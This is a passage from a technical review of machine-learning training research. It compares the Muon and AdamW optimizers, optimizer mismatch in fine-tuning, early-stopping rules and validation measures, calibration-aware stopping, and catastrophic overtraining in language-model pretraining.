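In *Nexus*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for such differences in language models with up to 3 billion parameters. They plotted average loss on later tasks against pretraining loss at successive checkpoints, and the curves for AdamW and Muon almost coincided. Muon's pretraining loss was 0.029 lower than AdamW's, and its average accuracy on the later tasks was 2.3 percentage points higher. The overlap suggests that the gain in accuracy came from the lower loss rather than from a better kind of solution.

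Their own method, Nexus, did separate the two quantities. It takes a series of small steps, each on a new batch of text and starting where the last step ended, then passes the total movement to AdamW as if it were a gradient. Because each step changes where the next gradient is measured, the method on average slightly favors parameters where the gradients of different batches agree. At such parameters, a step that helps with one source of text is more likely to help with others.

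The table compares AdamW and Nexus at 3 billion parameters. GSM8K is a test of grade-school mathematics problems, and the average covers eight tests.

| Training run | Pretraining loss, AdamW / Nexus | GSM8K, AdamW / Nexus | Average accuracy, AdamW / Nexus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main setting | 1.606 / 1.602 | 44% / 59% | 37.1% / 40.3% |
| Twice as much text | 1.591 / 1.588 | 54% / 62% | 38.0% / 41.7% |
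| Cosine learning-rate schedule | 1.526 / 1.528 | 60% / 59% | 41.0% / 43.4% |

The 15-point gain on GSM8K disappears under the cosine schedule, so it is not a reliable measure of the method's value. Nexus lowers the average loss on the later tasks by about 0.03 in all three settings, which is good evidence that an optimizer can improve later results at nearly the same pretraining loss. But switching AdamW to the cosine schedule raised average accuracy by 3.9 points, more than Nexus did in the main setting, and most of that gain came with a much lower loss.

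More agreement between gradients is not always better. When Chen and colleagues strengthened the preference further, agreement increased, but the pretraining loss rose to 1.622 and average accuracy fell to 37.7%. Nexus also slows Muon down, and Nexus with Muon did worse on later tasks than Nexus with AdamW.

### Fine-tuning with the other optimizer

Pretraining a model with Muon rather than Adam can affect how it responds to further training. Qu and colleagues pretrained two language models with 561 million parameters, one with each optimizer, and tuned them to similar benchmark scores. They then fine-tuned both models on Wikipedia text with each optimizer. The table gives each model's final perplexity as a fraction of its perplexity before fine-tuning. Lower is better, and only numbers in the same column are comparable.

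| Fine-tuning method | Pretrained with Muon | Pretrained with Adam |
|---|---|---|
| All weights, Muon | 0.716 | 0.719 |
| All weights, Adam | 0.739 | 0.710 |
| LoRA, Muon | 0.719 | 0.723 |
| LoRA, Adam | 0.733 | 0.721 |

When fine-tuning changed all the weights, each model did better with the optimizer used to pretrain it. The best learning rate was also lower with the other optimizer, which suggests that large updates from a different optimizer damage what the model learned in pretraining. LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them, reduced the disadvantage of switching optimizers by 39% for the Muon-pretrained model and 78% for the Adam-pretrained one.

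The effect was larger on some practical tasks. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which was pretrained with Adam, reached 61.7% on GSM8K after full fine-tuning with Adam and 57.4% with Muon. With LoRA, both optimizers reached about 59.6%. On commonsense questions, the choice of optimizer made almost no difference even with full fine-tuning. An optimizer that is faster for pretraining can therefore be the worse choice for fine-tuning a model that was pretrained with a different optimizer.

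### What each comparison holds equal

The studies of Muon seem to disagree partly because they hold different things equal.

| Study | Held equal | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dragutinović and colleagues, routing task | Training loss, near zero | Unseen pairings | SGD beats simplified Muon |
| Ruan and colleagues, experiments | Training budget | Altered inputs and new tasks | Muon usually leads |
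| Chen and colleagues | Pretraining loss | Later language tasks | Muon and AdamW match |
| Qu and colleagues | Benchmark scores, roughly | Text after fine-tuning | The pretraining optimizer does best |

For language models, the simplest explanation of the two results is that Muon's whole advantage comes from learning faster. It would then lead AdamW at an equal budget and match it at an equal loss. This explanation is less certain for images, because Chen and colleagues tested only language models. Plotting accuracy on altered photographs against accuracy on clean ones, at checkpoints throughout training, would show whether Muon has an additional advantage on images.

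The match between Muon and AdamW is also consistent with the routing and counting experiments, which compare Muon with SGD on tasks where a network can fit every training example without finding the rule behind them. Ordinary language tests may contain few such tasks, or AdamW may miss the rule as often as Muon does.

Chen and colleagues' result is also consistent with the fine-tuning results, because they compared pretrained models without further training, whereas Qu and colleagues found differences in how models respond to further training. Those differences make a Muon result from Ruan and colleagues more impressive. Ruan and colleagues fine-tuned all their language models with Adam, which should have put the Muon-trained ones at a disadvantage, but those models still reached lower perplexity. It is unknown whether they would have done so if all the models had started from the same pretraining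 loss.

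## How the stopping point and the measure are chosen

Theorems about early stopping usually assume an oracle who knows the true coefficients and can stop training at the best step, but a user has only the data. Xu, Yuan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Towards Data-Algorithm Dependent Generalization* that noise in a validation set makes it impossible to find the exact best step, so a guarantee is useful in practice only if a range of stopping times works.

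They proved that such a range exists for linear regression with infinitely many features whose variances fall like i^(−a), with a above 1. At step size η, the excess risk goes to zero as the sample size n grows if the number of steps is much larger than 1/η and much smaller than n/η. With 10,000 examples and a step size of 0.1, that means, very loosely, well above 10 steps and well below 100,000. They also trained a convolutional network on MNIST digits with 20% label noise. Its test error was 2.88% at its lowest and 19.9% at the end of training, so even a badly timed stop could have helped.

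### Holding out data

Most users replace the oracle with a validation set. They measure the loss on these held-out examples after every epoch and save a copy of the model whenever that loss reaches a new low. Training ends when a fixed number of epochs, called the patience, pass without a new low. The user then restores the best saved copy.

| Epoch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
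|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation loss | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.55 |

With a patience of three, this run ends after epoch 10 and the user keeps the model from epoch 7. With a patience of two, it ends after epoch 6 and the user keeps the model from epoch 4. Both rules stop the run before epoch 12, which has the lowest loss in the table.

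Prechelt compared 14 automatic stopping criteria on 12 tasks in *Automatic early stopping using cross validation* (1998). Some stopped training when the validation error had risen a certain percentage above its minimum, and others when it had risen several times in a row. On average, the slower criteria improved generalization by about 4% and took about four times as long.

Holding out data leaves fewer examples to train on. In the earlier two-direction example, with a weak coefficient of 0.5, noise variance 1 and 100 examples, holding out 20 raises the lowest excess risk that stopping can reach from 0.0120 to 0.0146. That is still lower than the 0.0200 from training to convergence on all 100. The user can undo most of this increase by retraining on the full sample for the training time that worked best on the 80 examples. That time is about 18, and it gives an excess risk of 0.0120 on the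 full sample.

Finding that time with only 20 validation examples is harder. The converged model's true squared error is about 0.010 higher than the best stopped model's, but label noise alone gives the measured difference a typical error of about 0.05. Reducing that error to the size of the true difference would take roughly 400 validation examples.

Choosing the lowest of many noisy measurements also makes the chosen model look better than it is. If 20 checkpoints are equally good and their validation losses have independent errors of typical size 0.01, the lowest measured loss will be about 0.019 below that checkpoint's true loss. Neighboring checkpoints make similar mistakes on the same examples, so the bias in a real run is usually smaller. An unbiased estimate still requires a test set that was not used to choose the checkpoint.

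### When cross-validation fails

Leave-one-out cross-validation uses every example for both training and testing. For each example, the user trains on all the others and, after every training step, records the squared error on the one left out. The user then averages these errors over the examples.

Patil, Wu and Tibshirani (2024), in *Failures and Successes of Cross-Validation for Early-Stopped Gradient Descent*, proved that for least squares this average tracks the true risk throughout training when the numbers of examples and features are both large. In the limit, stopping where the average is lowest gives the same risk as the oracle's choice. The proof does not require the true relationship to be linear. Computed directly, the average takes one training run per example, but the paper also gives a faster way to get the same numbers.

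Generalized cross-validation, a popular shortcut, needs only one run. It divides the training error by (1 − d/n)², where d is the sum of the fitted fractions over all directions. The shortcut works for ridge regression, which stopped gradient descent closely resembles, but Patil and colleagues proved that it fails for gradient descent at almost any stopping time, even when the true model is linear and all features have the same variance. In their simulation with 3,000 examples and 6,000 features, the shortcut's estimate was far from the true risk, while the leave-one-out estimate stayed accurate.

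The shortcut can give an estimate that is far too large. As a simplified example, suppose there are more features than examples, the variation in the labels is spread evenly over the sample's directions, and training has fitted 99% of these directions completely and the rest not at all. The training error is then 1% of the label variance, and the shortcut divides it by 0.01², which gives an estimate 100 times the label variance. Ridge regression with a small penalty avoids this because the fractions it leaves unfitted, λ/(s + λ), shrink at the same rate in every direction as λ decreases, whereas under gradient descent the unfitted fractions shrink at very different rates.

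### Rules that need no held-out data

Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu published a stopping rule for kernel regression in 2014 that uses only the training inputs, the noise variance σ² and a limit B on the size of the target function (they set B to 1). Training stops just before the time t at which

(σ²/n) · [min(1, s₁t) + min(1, s₂t) + …] > B²/(4e²t)

where e is about 2.718. The left side estimates the error from fitting noise, counting each direction as fully fitted once its variance exceeds 1/t. The right side stands for the signal that training may still have missed.

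The discrepancy principle, which stops training when the training error falls to the noise level, also needs σ². The table applies both rules to the two-direction example, using the correct σ² and B and setting the training error to its average value.

| Rule | Time, weak coefficient 0.5 | Excess risk | Time, weak coefficient 10 | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 22 | 0.0120 | 460 | 0.0199 |
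| Complexity rule | 4.1 | 0.0123 | 171 | 0.050 |
| Discrepancy principle | 2.4 | 0.0187 | 196 | 0.037 |
| No stopping | none | 0.0200 | none | 0.0200 |

Both rules stop too soon. When the weak coefficient is 0.5, this does little harm under the complexity rule, but when it is 10, training to convergence would have worked better than either rule. The complexity rule's guarantee covers how fast the error falls as the sample grows, but not the constant factor, so the error can still be large at any particular sample size.

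The table also makes the discrepancy principle look better than it is. With 100 examples and Gaussian noise, the average squared noise in a sample typically differs from σ² by about 0.14. The converged model's training error is on average only 0.02 below σ², so in many samples it would never reach the target and the rule would never stop training.

Hoang, Berret and colleagues (2026), in *A Data-dependent Early Stopping Rule using Rademacher Complexity with L1-norm*, avoid having to know the noise level. (Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of models can fit random labels.) For a linear model with coefficients w, they bound the population risk, measured as absolute error, by

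average absolute training error + 2C‖w‖/√n + a constant

where C limits the length of the inputs. During training the error term falls and the length of w grows. The rule calculates from the training data when the sum will stop falling, without running gradient descent.

They tested the rule on the last layer of a small network that tells handwritten 3s from 5s, with 10 coefficients and 10,000 training examples. The rule chose step 342, and the test loss was lowest at step 356. To four decimals, the loss was 0.1166 at both steps and 0.1172 at convergence, so stopping early could gain almost nothing. With heavy-tailed synthetic inputs and 256 features, the rule was off by one step with 16,384 examples, but with 512 examples it stopped training before it began. The rule also fails when there are more features than examples, which is where overfitting is often a concern.

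### Ranking checkpoints and ending the run

A user with a validation set still has to choose what to measure on it. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *Don't stop me now*, found that the measure that matters in use, such as accuracy, is usually good for picking a model from a finished run but can be bad for deciding when to stop training.

They trained small networks on 26 tabular datasets for up to 20,000 epochs and recorded every epoch, so they could compare choosing the best epoch afterwards with stopping after 20 epochs without improvement. For each choice they calculated the gap, which is how far the selected model's test score fell below the best test score in the run, as a percentage of that best score. The table shows the gap that only 5% of runs exceeded, for networks trained with cross-entropy. Macro-F1 is a score that gives rare classes the same weight as common ones.

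| Score that matters | Measure watched | Chosen after the full run | Stopped with patience 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Cross-entropy | 12.5% | 17.1% |
| Accuracy | Accuracy | 10.4% | 19.8% |
| Macro-F1 | Cross-entropy | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| Macro-F1 | Macro-F1 | 17.1% | 43.4% |

One likely reason is that accuracy changes in discrete steps. The smallest datasets leave about 135 validation examples, so each step is about 0.7 percentage points, and the stopping rule does not count a tie as an improvement. A network can easily go 20 epochs without classifying one more example correctly while its loss is still falling. A patience of 20 is also very short for a run of up to 20,000 epochs. Apicella and colleagues tested no other value, so a longer patience might have narrowed the difference.

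The results were different for ResNet-50 networks trained with cross-entropy on two image datasets. Monitoring cross-entropy led to an accuracy gap of 18.3%, both after the full run and with early stopping. Monitoring accuracy led to a gap of 1.8% after the full run and 3.0% with early stopping. The validation loss reached its minimum long before accuracy peaked.

### Confidence and the validation loss

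Growing confidence can raise a network's test loss while its test error falls, as in the long CIFAR-10 run of Soudry and colleagues. Suppose a two-class model gives its answers a probability of 99% but is right only 90% of the time. If it later gives them 99.9% and is right 92% of the time, its error has fallen but its cross-entropy loss has risen, because the loss penalizes confident wrong answers more heavily.

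| Model | Stated confidence | Correct | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy with honest confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 99% | 90% | 0.470 | 0.325 |
| Later | 99.9% | 92% | 0.554 | 0.279 |

A stopping rule based on cross-entropy would keep the earlier model, even though the later one separates the classes better. The later model's only disadvantage is its higher loss, which a user can easily bring below the earlier model's by lowering the later model's predicted confidence to 92%.

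*Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) bases a stopping rule on this distinction. It splits the loss into *refinement error*, which remains after the best possible correction of the probabilities, and *calibration error*, which the correction removes. The later model in the table has a refinement error of 0.279 and a calibration error of 0.275. The two errors usually reach their minima at different times, so the epoch with the lowest total loss usually minimizes neither.

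They therefore recommend stopping at the lowest refinement error and correcting the probabilities afterwards. To estimate refinement error after each epoch, they use *temperature scaling*, which raises all the model's probabilities to the same power, chosen to minimize validation loss, and rescales them to sum to 1. This does not change which class the model ranks first, so accuracy stays the same.

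The table compares this rule with stopping at the lowest validation loss. Each entry is an average over ten runs, and every model had temperature scaling at the end.

| Network and data | Test loss, stopped on loss | Test loss, stopped on refinement | Accuracy, stopped on loss | Accuracy, stopped on refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.161 | 0.154 | 94.6% | 95.1% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 1.015 | 0.983 | 73.2% | 73.0% |
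| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.123 | 0.120 | 95.9% | 96.3% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.798 | 0.771 | 78.4% | 78.5% |

The rule lowers the loss by 2% to 4%. It raises accuracy by about half a point on CIFAR-10 but has no clear effect on accuracy on CIFAR-100. On tabular data, the benefit is apparent only in datasets with about 10,000 examples or more, because small validation sets make the estimates too noisy.

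Stopping on the loss can be too early or too late. Berta and colleagues solved a model of logistic regression in which an explicit penalty replaces training time. When most features were equally informative, calibration error usually reached its minimum at a stronger penalty than refinement error, which corresponds to an earlier stop. When only a few of many features were informative, the order reversed, so choosing the penalty by the loss would fit the data too closely. Choosing it by refinement error instead lowered the final loss by up to 25% in this model.

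Temperature scaling can correct overconfidence only when the model still ranks the answers well. In logistic regression with noisy labels, fitting every label can also turn the classifier's weight vector in the wrong direction, which temperature scaling cannot correct.

### When people judge the output

With language models, the validation loss can be a poor guide to what users want. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described an early example in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT. When they fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers written by people, the validation loss began to rise after one epoch, but further epochs improved both human ratings and the scores of a model trained to predict those ratings. They trained for 16 epochs and used the predicted ratings to choose the final model.

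The validation loss measures how much probability the model gives, word by word, to one reference answer. A person rating the output sees only what the model writes, and may be just as happy with a different answer. As a model grows more confident, its loss on the reference answers can rise without its own answers getting worse. Stopping at the lowest validation loss would have produced a model that people liked less.

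### Pretraining and later fine-tuning

Most language models are trained further after pretraining, so the best place to stop pretraining may depend on that later training. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, and fine-tuned each one to follow instructions. They tuned the learning rate separately for each checkpoint.

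Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving as it trained on more text. After fine-tuning, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse at following instructions than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on several standard tests of reasoning and knowledge. Its performance fell to roughly the level of the 1.5-trillion-token version. This effect is called *catastrophic overtraining*. It did not appear in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens, which is far less text per parameter.

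Their explanation is that longer pretraining makes a model more sensitive to any change in its weights. They showed this by adding random noise to the weights of small models. The same amount of noise did more damage after longer pretraining, and beyond some point the extra damage outweighed the gains from pretraining longer.

They also proved a version for a two-layer linear network, which learns the features of its task from strongest to weakest. Learning a feature of strength a lowers the pretraining loss by a². But if random noise of variance γ² is then added to every weight, the new feature adds at least 2dγ²a to the loss, where d is the width of the network. Learning a feature weaker than 2dγ² therefore increases the loss of the noisy network. With d = 100 and γ = 0.05, that threshold is 0.5, so learning a feature of strength 0.3 lowers the loss by 0.09 without noise but raises it by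 at least 0.15 − 0.09 = 0.06 with noise.

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute catastrophic overtraining mostly to the learning rate rather than the amount of text. Developers usually lower the learning rate toward the end of pretraining. The OLMo-1B checkpoints came from a single run that did this, so the later ones had both seen more text and trained at lower rates. Smaller steps let the model settle in sharper regions, where small changes to the weights alter its predictions more.

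SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, helps separate the two explanations because its learning rate stayed constant for most of pretraining and fell only at the end. Its sharpness was flat until the rate fell, then rose steeply, and the amount it forgot during fine-tuning jumped at the same point. If the number of tokens were the main cause, forgetting should have grown steadily throughout pretraining.

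Like the choice of optimizer, the learning rate used for fine-tuning affects how much a model forgets, even when models fit the new data equally well. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models of about a billion parameters and found that, at equal training loss, those fine-tuned at higher rates had lost more of their general abilities. A step twice as long changes the model's internal features about twice as much but lowers the loss by less than twice as much, so large steps cause more forgetting for the same reduction in loss.

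This account does not fully replace the original one. In their controlled experiments, Springer and colleagues trained each small model separately and lowered its learning rate to zero, and sensitivity still increased with the number of tokens. A longer schedule also has more steps at low learning rates, which might explain part of that increase, but neither paper tests this. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence on learning-rate decay is correlational and comes mostly from models with 1 to 3 billion parameters.

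*Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared learning rate schedules that end at zero, at 10% of the maximum rate and at the full rate, and scored the models before and after fine-tuning. It concluded that keeping the rate constant gives better fine-tuned models. A developer who chooses a schedule or checkpoint by pretraining loss alone may therefore pick one that performs worse after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning several candidates and comparing the results is more reliable, but it takes extra computation for each candidate.
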